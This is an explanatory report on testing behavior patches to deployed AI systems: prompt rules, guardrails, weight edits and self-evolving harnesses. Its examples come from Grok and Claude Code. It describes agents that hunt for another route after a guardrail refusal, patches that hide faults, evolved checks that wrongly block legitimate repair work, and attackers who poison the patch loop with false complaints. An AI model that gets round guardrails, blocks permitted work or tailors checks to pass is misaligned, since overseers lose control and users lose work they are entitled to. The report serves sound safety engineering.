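# Automated patching of deployed AI behavior: how fixes cause harm and how to test them first

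## What a behavior patch is and how a fix can cause harm

Automated patching corrects an AI system already in use through changes that software helps to find, write, test or apply. Most such systems run on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. It computes each piece from the text so far and from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. When a system misbehaves, the developer usually patches it instead of building a new one. A behavior patch is a change to the deployed system meant to correct one particular behavior. Some patches don't work, and others fix the fault but do damage elsewhere. That damage is harder to notice than a failed fix because the people who wrote the patch are watching the original fault.

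Suppose a manufacturer gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their files and sends email. A purchasing manager asks it to send a supplier "what they need for Thursday's call", and the assistant attaches a spreadsheet of the manufacturer's own costs and margins, labeled "Restricted". The assistant chose the wrong file without anyone attacking the system. This kind of assistant is an agent, a model that uses tools over a series of steps to pursue a goal. Its harness is the set of prompts, rule files, tools and checks that surround the model and make it an agent. The engineers can change the harness or the model, each in two common ways.

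In the harness, they could add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, telling the model not to send restricted files to anyone outside the company. This is rule injection, which means adding instructions or correction examples to the text a model reads before it answers. Or they could put a guardrail on the email tool. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks a system's inputs, outputs or actions, and this one would block any email with a restricted attachment addressed to someone outside the company.

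Changing the model means changing its weights. In model editing, engineers calculate a change to a few weights, meant to alter one fact or behavior. For example, if the model treats "Restricted" as a label for files that partners may see, an edit could tie the label to staff only. Editing needs a specific association like this, and an error such as attaching the wrong file may not involve one. Engineers can instead train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. People or an automated grader compare pairs of the assistant's emails, and training adjusts the weights to make emails like the preferred ones more likely. A quick round of this training to correct a deployed model is called an RLHF hotfix, after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

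### How the four patches compare

| Patch | Speed | Reach | Reversal | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Minutes | Every conversation that loads the prompt | Delete the line | Easy to read, hard to predict |
| Guardrail rule | Minutes to hours, once a check is in place | Only what the guardrail examines | Switch the rule off | Easy to read; software can test formal rules for conflicts |
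| Weight edit | Minutes to compute, given access to the weights | Aimed at one fact, often wider in practice | Restore the saved weights | Engineers can list the changed numbers but not read their meaning |
| Further training | Under an hour for small models, plus data work and testing | Potentially every answer | Restore the old model and lose the round's other gains | People can read the training examples, not the resulting change |

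A change to a system prompt takes effect in the next conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users regard system prompts, reproduces edits that xAI made within one week to the prompt behind its "Ask Grok" feature. Training can also be quick. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) report runs of two to five minutes for small models that label text, and 10 to 30 minutes for text-generating models with three to eight billion weights. Most of the work is in choosing examples, separating true failures from labeling errors, and checking the result.

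The prompt line can affect more behavior than its size suggests. In *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial search assistant at Huawei. They write that prompt patches are easier to ship than a retrained model, but go stale quickly and affect queries far from the original failure. A guardrail has the opposite weakness of covering too little. The rule on attachments, for example, does not stop an email with the same figures typed into its body.

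An engineer can't always tell what a prompt line will do by reading it. Two rules in plain English may contradict each other without anyone noticing until the model applies them. *VEPA* (2026), a method for updating guardrails, writes its rules in a formal language instead, so that a program can check them for overlap beforehand.

Rollback returns a system to its state before a patch. It takes a moment for a prompt or a guardrail and longer for a set of weights. It doesn't undo actions the system took while the patch was live, such as sending emails.

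Some patches also share features of more than one of the four kinds. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a short prefix, as long as 50 words or word fragments, that goes before the user's text like a prompt. The prefix doesn't change the model's weights and is as easy to remove as a line in a prompt, but it consists of numbers rather than readable text.

### The patch loop

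Whichever patch the engineers choose, the work follows a cycle called the patch loop: detect a failure, diagnose it, propose a patch, test it, release it and watch the result. The early steps are the most automated. LangSmith Engine, which the agent-tools company LangChain launched in May 2026, reads the logs of customers' agents, groups the failures, names a root cause and drafts a change to the prompt or code. By late August it had scanned over 60 million logged runs and found more than 20,000 issues, according to *New in LangSmith Engine* (Saltzgaber and Tannyhill, 2026).

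That tally leaves out whatever Engine missed, and automated detection can miss a great deal. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examined programs that AI agents had written and improved. In four of five domains, the programs' own checks missed half or more of the failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one agent system in daily use, whose 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of its silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user would found more failures than any other detector. The collection consists of failures that the tests had missed, so the tests were certain to do poorly, but that doesn't explain why a person found more than the other monitors did.

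Diagnosis matters because one visible error can have several causes, and some of them call for none of the four patches. For example, the assistant's file search may have returned the wrong spreadsheet, or the label may never have reached the model. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic pipeline for a support assistant at Argonne National Laboratory that sorts failures into missing documentation, failed search, bad prompt, model error and broken tool. The pipeline cut the share of failures with no identifiable cause from 41.4% to 14.2%. After tuning, it agreed with human experts on 123 of 150 cases. In the other 27, its diagnosis would point to a different repair than the experts' would.

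Testing is less settled. When Engine came out, VentureBeat reported in *LangSmith Engine closes the agent debugging loop automatically* that it detected failures, drafted fixes and prevented regressions in one pass. In August, however, Saltzgaber and Tannyhill still listed automatically running proposed fixes against a customer's test data as future work. Other teams do automate this step, often by replaying recorded cases through the patched system and comparing the results with those from the unpatched one. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that repairs a recommender system's development tools, and whose designers keep the test cases and acceptance rules out of its control. If the same failure recurs after release, it can reopen the case.

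A person usually still decides whether to release a patch. At Disney, agents diagnose bad recommendations and write code changes, but a named engineer must promote each one (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026, *AURA*). Jiang and colleagues likewise let only their experts change the live system. Huawei's search assistant is an exception. Software proposes patches to the assistant's written guidelines, tests them by replay and keeps those that pass, without a person approving each one.

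### Four kinds of harm

A regression is a case that the system handled correctly before a patch and handles wrongly after it. For example, the assistant used to summarize restricted cost reports for the manufacturer's own managers, but after the patch it leaves out the figures. Regressions are hard to see in an average score because new successes offset them. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) reports that removing the check on individual cases from an automated improvement loop raised the final test score slightly, from 34.2 to 35.0, but also raised the regression rate from 3.1% to 14.8%.

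Over-blocking means refusing legitimate work. For example, the new guardrail stops a company lawyer from emailing a restricted contract to the client who has to sign it. Each such refusal is a false positive, and it is also a regression if the email would have gone out before the guardrail was added. Ordinary security fixes can over-block too. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repair software vulnerabilities, found that some agents added a check broader than the flaw it was supposed to catch.

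A patch can also hide a fault without removing it. For example, the assistant might stop attaching restricted files but paste their contents into the email instead. Some agents in *PatchBench* stopped a crash by deleting the operation behind it, which blocked the original attack but also broke a feature the program needed. A check that only repeats the original failure will pass a patch like that. Monitoring can also make a hidden fault look fixed. LangSmith Engine automatically closes issues that no longer appear in the logs, which is sensible if the fault is gone but misleading if it now takes a different form.

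The last kind of harm occurs when an attacker manipulates the patch process. For example, an outsider could repeatedly and falsely complain that the assistant wrongly withheld files from a trusted partner. The patching loop would treat the complaints as failures and draft a rule that allows files to be sent to the outsider's address. An engineer might catch this at the approval step, but if the loop runs unattended, the tests would have to catch it.

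### Why side effects are hard to foresee

In ordinary software, a programmer can fix the function that picks attachments and be fairly sure that the spell-checker, which never calls that function, will run as before. A language model has no such partition. Its behavior is a probability distribution over answers,

$$p(y \mid s, x; \theta),$$

where *x* is the user's request, *s* the system prompt, *θ* the weights and *y* the answer. A prompt patch replaces *s* with a new prompt. A weight edit or a round of training replaces *θ*. Both quantities enter the calculation for every request, so the line about restricted files is also in front of the model when someone asks for a translation or a lunch order. Usually it will make no visible difference there. The trouble is that nobody can establish this by reading the patch.

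A guardrail is outside the formula. It inspects *y* and either passes it unchanged or blocks it. This makes it the most contained of the four patches for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It is less contained for an agent, because the refusal becomes part of the text the agent reads at its next step, and the agent may look for another route, such as a file-sharing link.

Tests show that changing a model's weights can affect unrelated behavior. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) found that one model drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts after ten edits to its factual associations, including one about the capital of Albania. The change barely showed up on a yes-or-no benchmark. In tests by Atreja and colleagues, naive retraining on failure logs lowered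 scores by up to 43 points. But the size of the effect varies widely. Pope and colleagues found almost no change on two of three sets of prompts in a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

Randomness makes small effects even harder to see. A model may answer the same request differently on two runs, and Jiang and colleagues caution that a minor prompt change can produce an apparent gain that disappears on repetition. An apparent loss can also be due to chance, so rerunning the failed case once gives little evidence of whether a patch helped or hurt.

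### An early framework and the case for speed

Plans for correcting AI systems after release predate the automated loop. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity to set out what developers should do when a highly capable model proves dangerous in use. They sorted corrections into five groups:

- restrictions on particular users
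- limits on how often people can call the model
- restrictions on its capabilities or features
- restrictions on its uses
- shutdown

Output filters (a form of guardrail) and fine-tuning to remove a capability are both listed under capabilities. The list does not include rewritten system prompts.

The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Developers should also set up teams with response plans and thresholds for action, use customer contracts to reserve the right to make corrections, and share information with regulators and other developers. Automatic corrections suit cases where a person would be too slow, such as blocking a dangerous output before it is sent. People have to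 use their judgment in situations the thresholds don't cover.

The framework treats correction mainly as the remedy. It recognizes that withdrawing a model can break customers' applications, and it calls for fallback systems. Only one sentence deals with repairs that go wrong, a reminder to test that the fix has not created new problems. That emphasis made sense because the main fear behind the framework was that companies would hesitate to act at all.

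The fear was reasonable, and it is the main argument for fast patching. The assistant may send out another spreadsheet while the manufacturer's engineers test their fix. Arif and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that vendors typically released major model updates once or twice a year, leaving customers to run models with known safety gaps in between. *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (2024) had already defined a hotfix for such gaps as a small, temporary, time-critical improvement that can be obtained quickly. Its hotfixes cut the leakage of email addresses by up to 99.30% without a measurable loss on a standard programming test. A programming test would not reveal most of the side effects described above, but the result suggests that a quick fix need not be crude. Huawei's system reduced bad cases by 38.9% in a 14-day live trial, though the trial covered the whole system, including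 live checks of the catalog, not just the patches.

Engineers can sometimes gain time to test a patch in other ways, such as limiting the model's tools, which is one of the corrections that O'Brien and colleagues list. The manufacturer could take the email tool away from its assistant and have staff send their own attachments for a day or two. If nobody can take over the agent's work at short notice, the engineers have to choose between leaving a known fault in place and releasing a patch they have only half tested.

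## Adding corrections and rules to the prompt

Engineers usually try a prompt patch first because it is quick, but where to put it is less obvious. Many AI systems call a language model several times to handle one request, each time with a different prompt, and a correction could go into any of those prompts. In one experiment, the step that caused the most failures was the worst place for the correction.

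### Where to put a correction

*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studied a customer-service agent for an online shop. The agent has four modules, each a separate call to a language model. A query rewriter restates the customer's message, and a planner works out what the customer wants. A router picks a tool, such as the one that cancels orders, and fills in the details. A response generator then writes the reply.

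Suppose the manufacturer's email assistant had the same design. Its router chose the restricted spreadsheet, so an engineer might add examples of correct choices to the router's prompt. Examples in the rewriter's prompt might fix the failure earlier, since the rewriter had passed on the phrase "what they need for Thursday's call" without indicating that "they" were outside the company.

To compare such options, Yoon and Kim needed a score for the whole system. After each task, a judge model rated the fault in each module's output from 0 (none) to 0.99. The failure index *F* combines the four ratings:

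$$F = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log(1 - s_i),$$

where *s*ᵢ is the rating for module *i*. Lower is better. A faultless module adds nothing, a rating of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and a rating of 0.95 adds about 3, so one severe fault outweighs several mild ones. The index also tracks what the agent does. On the test tasks it averaged 1.87 when the agent's first tool was the right one and 4.69 when it was not.

They then measured how much each module contributed to the failures. They replaced one module's output with a reference answer from a stronger model, reran the modules after it, and recorded how far *F* fell:

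$$\Delta F_i = F(\text{original run}) - F(\text{run with the reference answer at module } i).$$

Replacing the router's output lowered *F* by an average of 1.018 on 500 diagnosis tasks, with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the underlying model. The average drop was 0.817 for the planner, 0.589 for the response generator and 0.357 for the rewriter. The router also ranked as the main source of failure with two other models and in a small set of airline tasks.

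The patch was a block of five correction examples, each showing an input, the module's wrong output and the right output. Yoon and Kim picked the most severe errors from the diagnosis tasks, added the examples to one module's prompt and left its instructions unchanged. They then ran the patched agent on 111 new tasks. The table shows the change in *F* for each model, where a plus sign means the agent got worse. The last column shows a measure, explained below, of how the modules depend on one another.

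| Model | Test tasks | *F* before the patch | Change with router patched | Change with rewriter patched | Compensation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 111 | 3.687 | +0.243 | −0.191 | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-32b | 49 | 3.533 | +0.683 | −0.659 | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | 3.601 | −0.013 | −0.402 | 0% |

Patching the router made two of the three agents worse. The share of tasks on which the agent chose the right first tool fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with gpt-4o-mini and from 44.9% to 24.5% with Qwen3-32b. Patching the rewriter, the module that contributed least to the failures, lowered *F* for all three agents.

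The Qwen results are the most dramatic but also the least reliable, because the model had only 50 diagnosis tasks and 49 test tasks, and its correction examples came from gpt-4o-mini's mistakes instead of its own. The rewriter patch improved Qwen's failure index but left its share of correct first tools unchanged at 44.9%, so the gain was in how the judge rated the modules' text.

### Why correcting the router backfired

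Yoon and Kim propose that later modules adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones. For example, the router tends to give an item's name where the shop's system expects a catalog number, and the response generator words its reply accordingly. If the router's output changes, the response generator receives input that no longer suits it. The experiment did not train the modules on one another's output, so "adapt" can only mean that their prompts and the model's tendencies happen to be compatible.

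The compensation rate is meant to capture this fit. Yoon and Kim ran each task twice, replacing everything before the router with reference answers. In one run the router worked from this cleaner input, and in the other they kept its original output. If letting the router respond lowered *F* by more than 0.05, the task counted as compensated. The router patch harmed the two models with high rates but not Llama 4 Scout, which had a rate of zero. Yoon and Kim measured the rates before they tried any patches, so they did not choose the measure to fit the outcome.

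The evidence covers only three models, and the paper calls the link a correlation. The measure also doesn't seem to match the theory closely. It records whether the router does better when its input improves, not whether the response generator relies on the router's mistakes.

A simpler explanation might be the examples themselves. All five examples in the router's prompt showed the agent choosing the wrong tool. In one, a customer asked to change a shipping address and the router picked the tool for changing the items in the order. But in most of the errors Yoon and Kim sampled from the test tasks, the router chose the right tool and formatted its details wrongly. The five extreme cases may have taught the router to switch tools when it should have kept its choice. After the patch, it chose a different tool on 9.9% of tasks.

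Other repairs to the router had little effect, which also suggests that the examples were the problem. Having GPT-5 rewrite the router's instructions changed *F* by −0.014, and giving the router a stronger model made almost no difference either. Fixing the router could still help considerably, since *F* fell by 2.007 when the researchers gave the router the reference answer.

These results don't support a general rule of patching upstream. The patch tests cover one shop, one arrangement of modules and only the first action in each conversation. The rewriter patch on its own produced no statistically significant gain for any model after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.086 for gpt-4o-mini). The difference between the two positions is well supported (*p* = 0.008 for the same model). All three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and nobody has shown whether newer models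 respond to correction examples the same way.

Yoon and Kim's study does justify trying the same correction in more than one place and measuring how each placement affects the quality of the replies. Measuring only how much the replies change isn't enough. In the study, patching the router changed the agent's final replies as much as patching the rewriter did, although one patch did harm and the other seemed to help.

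### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

A bad line in a live product's prompt reaches every user at once. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, and in 2025 the company had to explain two prompt changes that went wrong within eight weeks of each other.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorized and a breach of its policies, so there was no legitimate fault to fix. Although the change concerned one topic, for a few hours Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics.

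Whoever made this change bypassed xAI's review process for prompts, so testing could not catch it. Neowin (2025) reported that the company did not disclose who was responsible. xAI promised new controls to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and it began publishing the prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

That did not prevent the next failure. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to the code that feeds Grok restored a set of deprecated instructions, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). They included the phrases "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post" (Dataconomy, 2025). The wording suggests they were meant to make replies candid and suited to the conversation. But some conversations on X were extremist, and Grok adopted their tone. It called itself "MechaHitler"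 (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

The July fault was in the code that assembles the prompt, and xAI stressed that the underlying model had not changed. Testing the model alone would therefore have missed the fault, and so would reading the current prompt if the old lines came from somewhere else. A test has to run on the full text that the model receives in production. It also has to include hostile posts, because an instruction to match a post's tone looks harmless when all the test posts are polite.

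xAI went on using prompts for repairs. A week later it found that Grok 4, when users asked what it thought about a contested subject, would search for Elon Musk's opinions and align its answer with them. The company corrected this with another change to the system prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported.

### An instruction to be brief in Claude Code

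The clearest published case of an ordinary, well-meant prompt line doing harm comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, lets a model read files, run commands and edit software. In spring 2026, users complained that the agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

One was a prompt patch. The new model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. The company tested the line for several weeks, saw no regressions and released it on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew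 the line on April 20.

A limit on message length can affect the quality of code because the model's own notes between steps are part of the text it works from. Anthropic observes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limit probably removed some useful reasoning along with the padding. The company also says that the harm arose in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of the limit in an older prompt might have missed it.

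The original tests missed the drop because they did not include the evaluation that showed it. Small drops are also hard to separate from chance. If an agent solves about 70% of its tasks, a test needs roughly 1,900 tasks for each version for a drop of three percentage points to be twice the standard error. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a few dozen tasks would still not be enough.

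The other two changes were not prompt lines, though they were also fixes with side effects:

- **Less reasoning by default.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much faster responses. Here the tests detected the cost and the company misjudged how much users would mind it. It reversed the change on April 7, after 34 days.
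- **Clearing old reasoning.** On March 26, the company began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper and faster to resume. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10, after 15 days. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had gone stale. An unrelated display change also hid it from most of the staff's own sessions.

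The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It says specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the prompt, and continues to measure the effect of individual lines.

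InfoQ (2026) relays a Reddit user's report that the instructions on length were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A single user's report is weak evidence, but anyone who can read the assembled prompt can easily check the claim, and engineers should check the prompt this way after any rollback.

### Rule files that change little

An added line can cause harm, as in these incidents, but larger comparisons find that many have little effect on whether the agent succeeds. Programmers often give a coding agent a context file, commonly named AGENTS.md, with standing rules and a description of the project. The agent reads it at the start of each session, so it is a form of rule injection. More than 60,000 public software projects have one.

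*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without context files. It used 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had committed a context file. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the well-known projects and by 2 points on the lesser-known ones. Developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

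The agents acted on the rules. When a file mentioned a particular package-management tool, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. The generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and GPT-5.2 did up to 22% more reasoning. So the instructions changed what the agents did without making them noticeably more likely to solve the problem. The files' descriptions of the project also did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

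*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which context files reduced, rather than increased, the time and text that OpenAI's Codex agents used. However, that study did not control for how the rules reached the model.

This evidence is only partly reassuring for someone writing a patch. The tasks were all in Python, a language that models know well, and Gloaguen and colleagues scored whether the code worked, not whether it was secure or followed the company's conventions. The average can also stay steady while some tasks get worse. Because agents readily follow these files, they are likely to act on a wrong rule or one that an attacker has added. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent can't learn from the project itself, and to test the file before adopting it.

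### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents now write their own rules of this kind. After a batch of tasks, a model reads the logs, looks for the causes of failure and edits the prompts, tools or checks for the next batch. Researchers call this harness evolution. The model's weights stay the same, but each round of edits patches the agent's behavior, and a later patch can undo what an earlier one fixed.

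Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this loss harness-level forgetting. Their remedy is to keep a set of past cases and count how many a proposed change would break:

$$D = \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[\,q(H,a)=1 \ \text{and}\ q(H',a)=0\,\big].$$

*A* is the set of saved cases, *H* the current harness and *H′* the proposed one. The function *q* is 1 if the harness handles the case correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so *D* is the number of regressions. The agent adopts the new harness only if it improves on the current task, produces valid output and keeps *D* within a limit *B*. The software that proposes changes has no access to the saved cases, so it can't tailor its edits to them.

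Kang and colleagues tested the limit on regressions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with six types of chore in sequence. They measured forgetting as the average drop from an earlier chore's best score to its final score. Forgetting was 10.94% with no limit and 2.64% with a limit of zero. The final success rate was similar, at 62.98% without the limit and 61.74% with it, compared with 47.12% for a harness that never changed.

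A limit of zero is not always best. In a series of four reading and reasoning tasks, the researchers tried four limits:

| Regressions allowed per change | Final average score | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39% |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22% |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00% |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45% |

Allowing one broken case produced the best final score, presumably because the strictest limit also rejected some useful changes. In a run of the same four tasks with a different model, the strict limit lowered final performance by more than five points, while forgetting stayed below half a percent with or without it. Even a limit of zero did not eliminate forgetting, because the saved cases are only a sample of what the agent could do before.

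Changes that aren't checked against earlier tasks can cause large losses on those tasks. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, used two harness-evolution methods to improve a coding agent on one type of task and then on another. With one method, Meta-Harness, the agent solved 94% of a sample of 50 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After five more rounds of evolution on adding new features, it solved 32% of the repair tasks. With the other method, the agent's repair score fell from 96% to zero after evolution on writing tests.

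A single rule caused that collapse. While learning to write tests, the agent had acquired a check that rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. The check makes sense for writing tests, but it blocks repairs, which require changing the program itself. When the researchers added only this check to the best repair harness, its score again dropped from 96% to zero. Across all the runs, 87.1% of the newly broken tasks involved added checks or requirements of this sort. Changes to the agent's working procedure accounted for 8.2%. Reminders about time limits broke almost nothing, although in a separate trial they made the agent 79% slower.

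These figures are close to a worst case because each round of evolution used only the new type of task, and neither method tested its edits on the old one. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that losses depended on which part of the harness changed. The largest drop was about 4% or 5% for two kinds of change and 34.7% for another. The largest improvement was 110.2%, so refusing all changes would mean missing gains.

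One remedy is to state when a rule applies. *GUARD* (2026), a method for agents that edit themselves, adds a condition to any rule that causes isolated regressions and keeps a log of rejected edits so that the agent doesn't try them again. But the condition must identify the right cases. In an early version of their experiment, Zhao and colleagues saw an agent limit its tests-only rule to test-writing tasks. This would have solved the problem, but the agent recognized those tasks by a fixed phrase that the benchmark used in every request. Once the researchers reworded the requests, the agent stopped writing such conditions.

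The timing of checks also matters. *SEAGym* (2026) saved versions of an evolving harness and replayed each on the same 80 tasks. The final version was better than the original, but one version in between was broken. If the agent had been in daily use, people would have been using that broken version until the next update.

### Improvements that don't carry over

An evolved harness can also overfit, improving only on the tasks used to evolve it. This is easy to miss when researchers use the same benchmark to guide the changes and to report the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On those 34, the average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution.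 Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but not a large one.

The agents did worse when they had to judge their own work. Without test results to show which attempts had succeeded, GPT-5.4 made changes to its harness that lowered its score from 75.3% to 69.7%. The average across three models fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. Making five attempts with the original harness and letting the model choose among them raised the average to 72.3%. A patch loop that can't reliably recognize failure may therefore damage a system that was working well, and trying again may be an easier fix than adding a rule.

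Wang and colleagues also found a setting where harness changes helped a lot. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting the agent revise its whole harness as it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. The games give constant feedback, and agents benefit from building new tools, such as one that compares successive frames. But the agent adapted its harness to each game separately and the researchers scored it on that same game, so the result shows that an agent can adapt to the game it is playing, but not that the changes would help with the next one.

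Other experiments suggest that developers can reduce overfitting. *HarnessCompass* (2026) rejects task-specific edits. After making edits based on 50 software problems, it led a rival method by 3.0 points on those problems and by 5.7 points on 450 unseen ones. Overfitting would have made the lead smaller on the unseen problems. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimizer spent four rounds adjusting a few standing rules and small scripts on only three tasks, all about speeding up computer systems. The improvements carried over to similar tasks and to a different model, but not to unrelated kinds of work.

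## Generating guardrail rules from observed failures

A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, but a guardrail can enforce the same rule from outside the model. This makes good rules more dependable, but it also means a bad rule does more damage, because the guardrail will block every case that matches it. Several systems now write such rules automatically from logged failures. *VEPA*, which researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina published in October 2026, is unusually explicit about how to keep bad rules out, so this section describes its procedure step by step.

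### From a logged failure to a rule

VEPA checks each action before the agent carries it out. It first turns the action into a typed record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each field accepts only values from a fixed list. When the manufacturer's assistant attached the restricted spreadsheet, the record might have included *data = confidential*, *recipient = external* and *authorization = none*. A language model fills in the record and enters "unknown" in any field whose value it can't determine from the log.

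A rule is a set of conditions on these fields plus a decision to allow or refuse. This one would have stopped the leak (the symbol ∧ means "and"):

$$\text{data} = \text{confidential} \;\wedge\; \text{recipient} = \text{external} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuse}$$

An ordinary program applies the rules, so the same record always gets the same decision. If no rule matches, the guardrail abstains and another component, such as a language model acting as a judge, has to decide.

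After each batch of actions, VEPA receives labels showing the correct decision for some of them. It keeps both the cases its rules got right and the ones they got wrong. A language model then reads the failures and proposes up to 30 patches per update, but it cannot put them into force. A patch can add a rule, delete one, rewrite a rule's conditions, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge several rules that make the same decision.

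### When two rules conflict

Suppose the refusal rule goes live, and a week later it stops an engineer from sending a restricted drawing to a contract manufacturer that has signed a confidentiality agreement. A manager marks the refusal as wrong. The model generates the obvious fix, a rule that allows sharing with authorized partners. Both rules now match the email, and they give opposite decisions.

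VEPA's verifier rejects any set of rules in which this could happen. It doesn't have to wait for such an email, because every field has a finite list of values. Two rules can match the same record unless there is some field on which they accept no value in common. Here the refusal accepts any authorization and the permission accepts any data, so nothing keeps them apart. The verifier sends the colliding record back to the model, which can try splitting the refusal by authorization:

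| Rule | Data | Recipient | Authorization | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusal | Confidential | External | Any | Refuse |
| Rejected permission | Any | External | Approved | Allow |
| Split, first half | Confidential | External | None or unknown | Refuse |
| Split, second half | Confidential | External | Approved | Allow |

The permission and the refusal can't both match the same record, so the guardrail allows the drawing to be sent and still blocks the spreadsheet. A simpler system could let refusals always override permissions, but then the permission would never have any effect on confidential files.

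VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a permission for any recipient whose authorization is "not revoked" would also match recipients whose authorization is unknown. Rule writers have to exclude "unknown" explicitly from negative conditions like this one.

Rules that never conflict can still be wrong. Suppose the supplier on Thursday's call is an approved partner, allowed to see drawings but not costs. The spreadsheet and the drawing would produce the same record (confidential, external, approved), and the split would let both through. No other rule could separate them, because the form has no field that distinguishes costs from drawings. VEPA can't add one, so an engineer would have to notice the problem and extend the vocabulary.

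### Weighing repairs against regressions

Each patch that passes the verifier gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for repairing failures and one for preserving decisions that were already correct. Both use F1, a common measure of classification. For a single decision, such as "refuse",

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where *P* is the share of refusals that were right and *R* is the share of cases needing refusal that got it. VEPA averages the F1 for "refuse" and the F1 for "allow", so a guardrail can't score well by refusing everything.

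The search keeps each candidate patch unless another beats it on both repair and preservation, and it builds further patches from those it keeps. At the end, it picks the patch whose lower score is highest. A patch scoring 0.82 for repair and 0.95 for preservation would therefore beat one scoring 0.90 and 0.80.

This selection rule doesn't account for how many cases lie behind each score. With 20 failures and 1,000 correct decisions, a patch that scores 0.90 for both repair and preservation would win over one that scores 0.85 for repair and 1.00 for preservation. If the scores were simple percentages, the winning patch would repair one more failure but cause 100 regressions. A fixed limit on the number of regressions, like the one Kang and colleagues used for evolving harnesses, would rule out that patch.

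Updates did much less harm in VEPA's tests. On a stream mixing three collections of cases, VEPA's updates made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 7.5% for AGrail and 8.5% for LiSA, two other guardrails that learn from feedback.

### The evidence gate

A new rule may have only a handful of cases behind it, so VEPA keeps it inactive until the evidence is strong enough. The program runs the rule over all the labeled cases so far and counts those that support its decision (*s*) and those that contradict it (*c*). If every error rate is equally likely at the start, which is the uniform or Beta(1,1) prior, the estimate of the rule's error rate *q* becomes

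$$q \sim \text{Beta}(1+c,\; 1+s).$$

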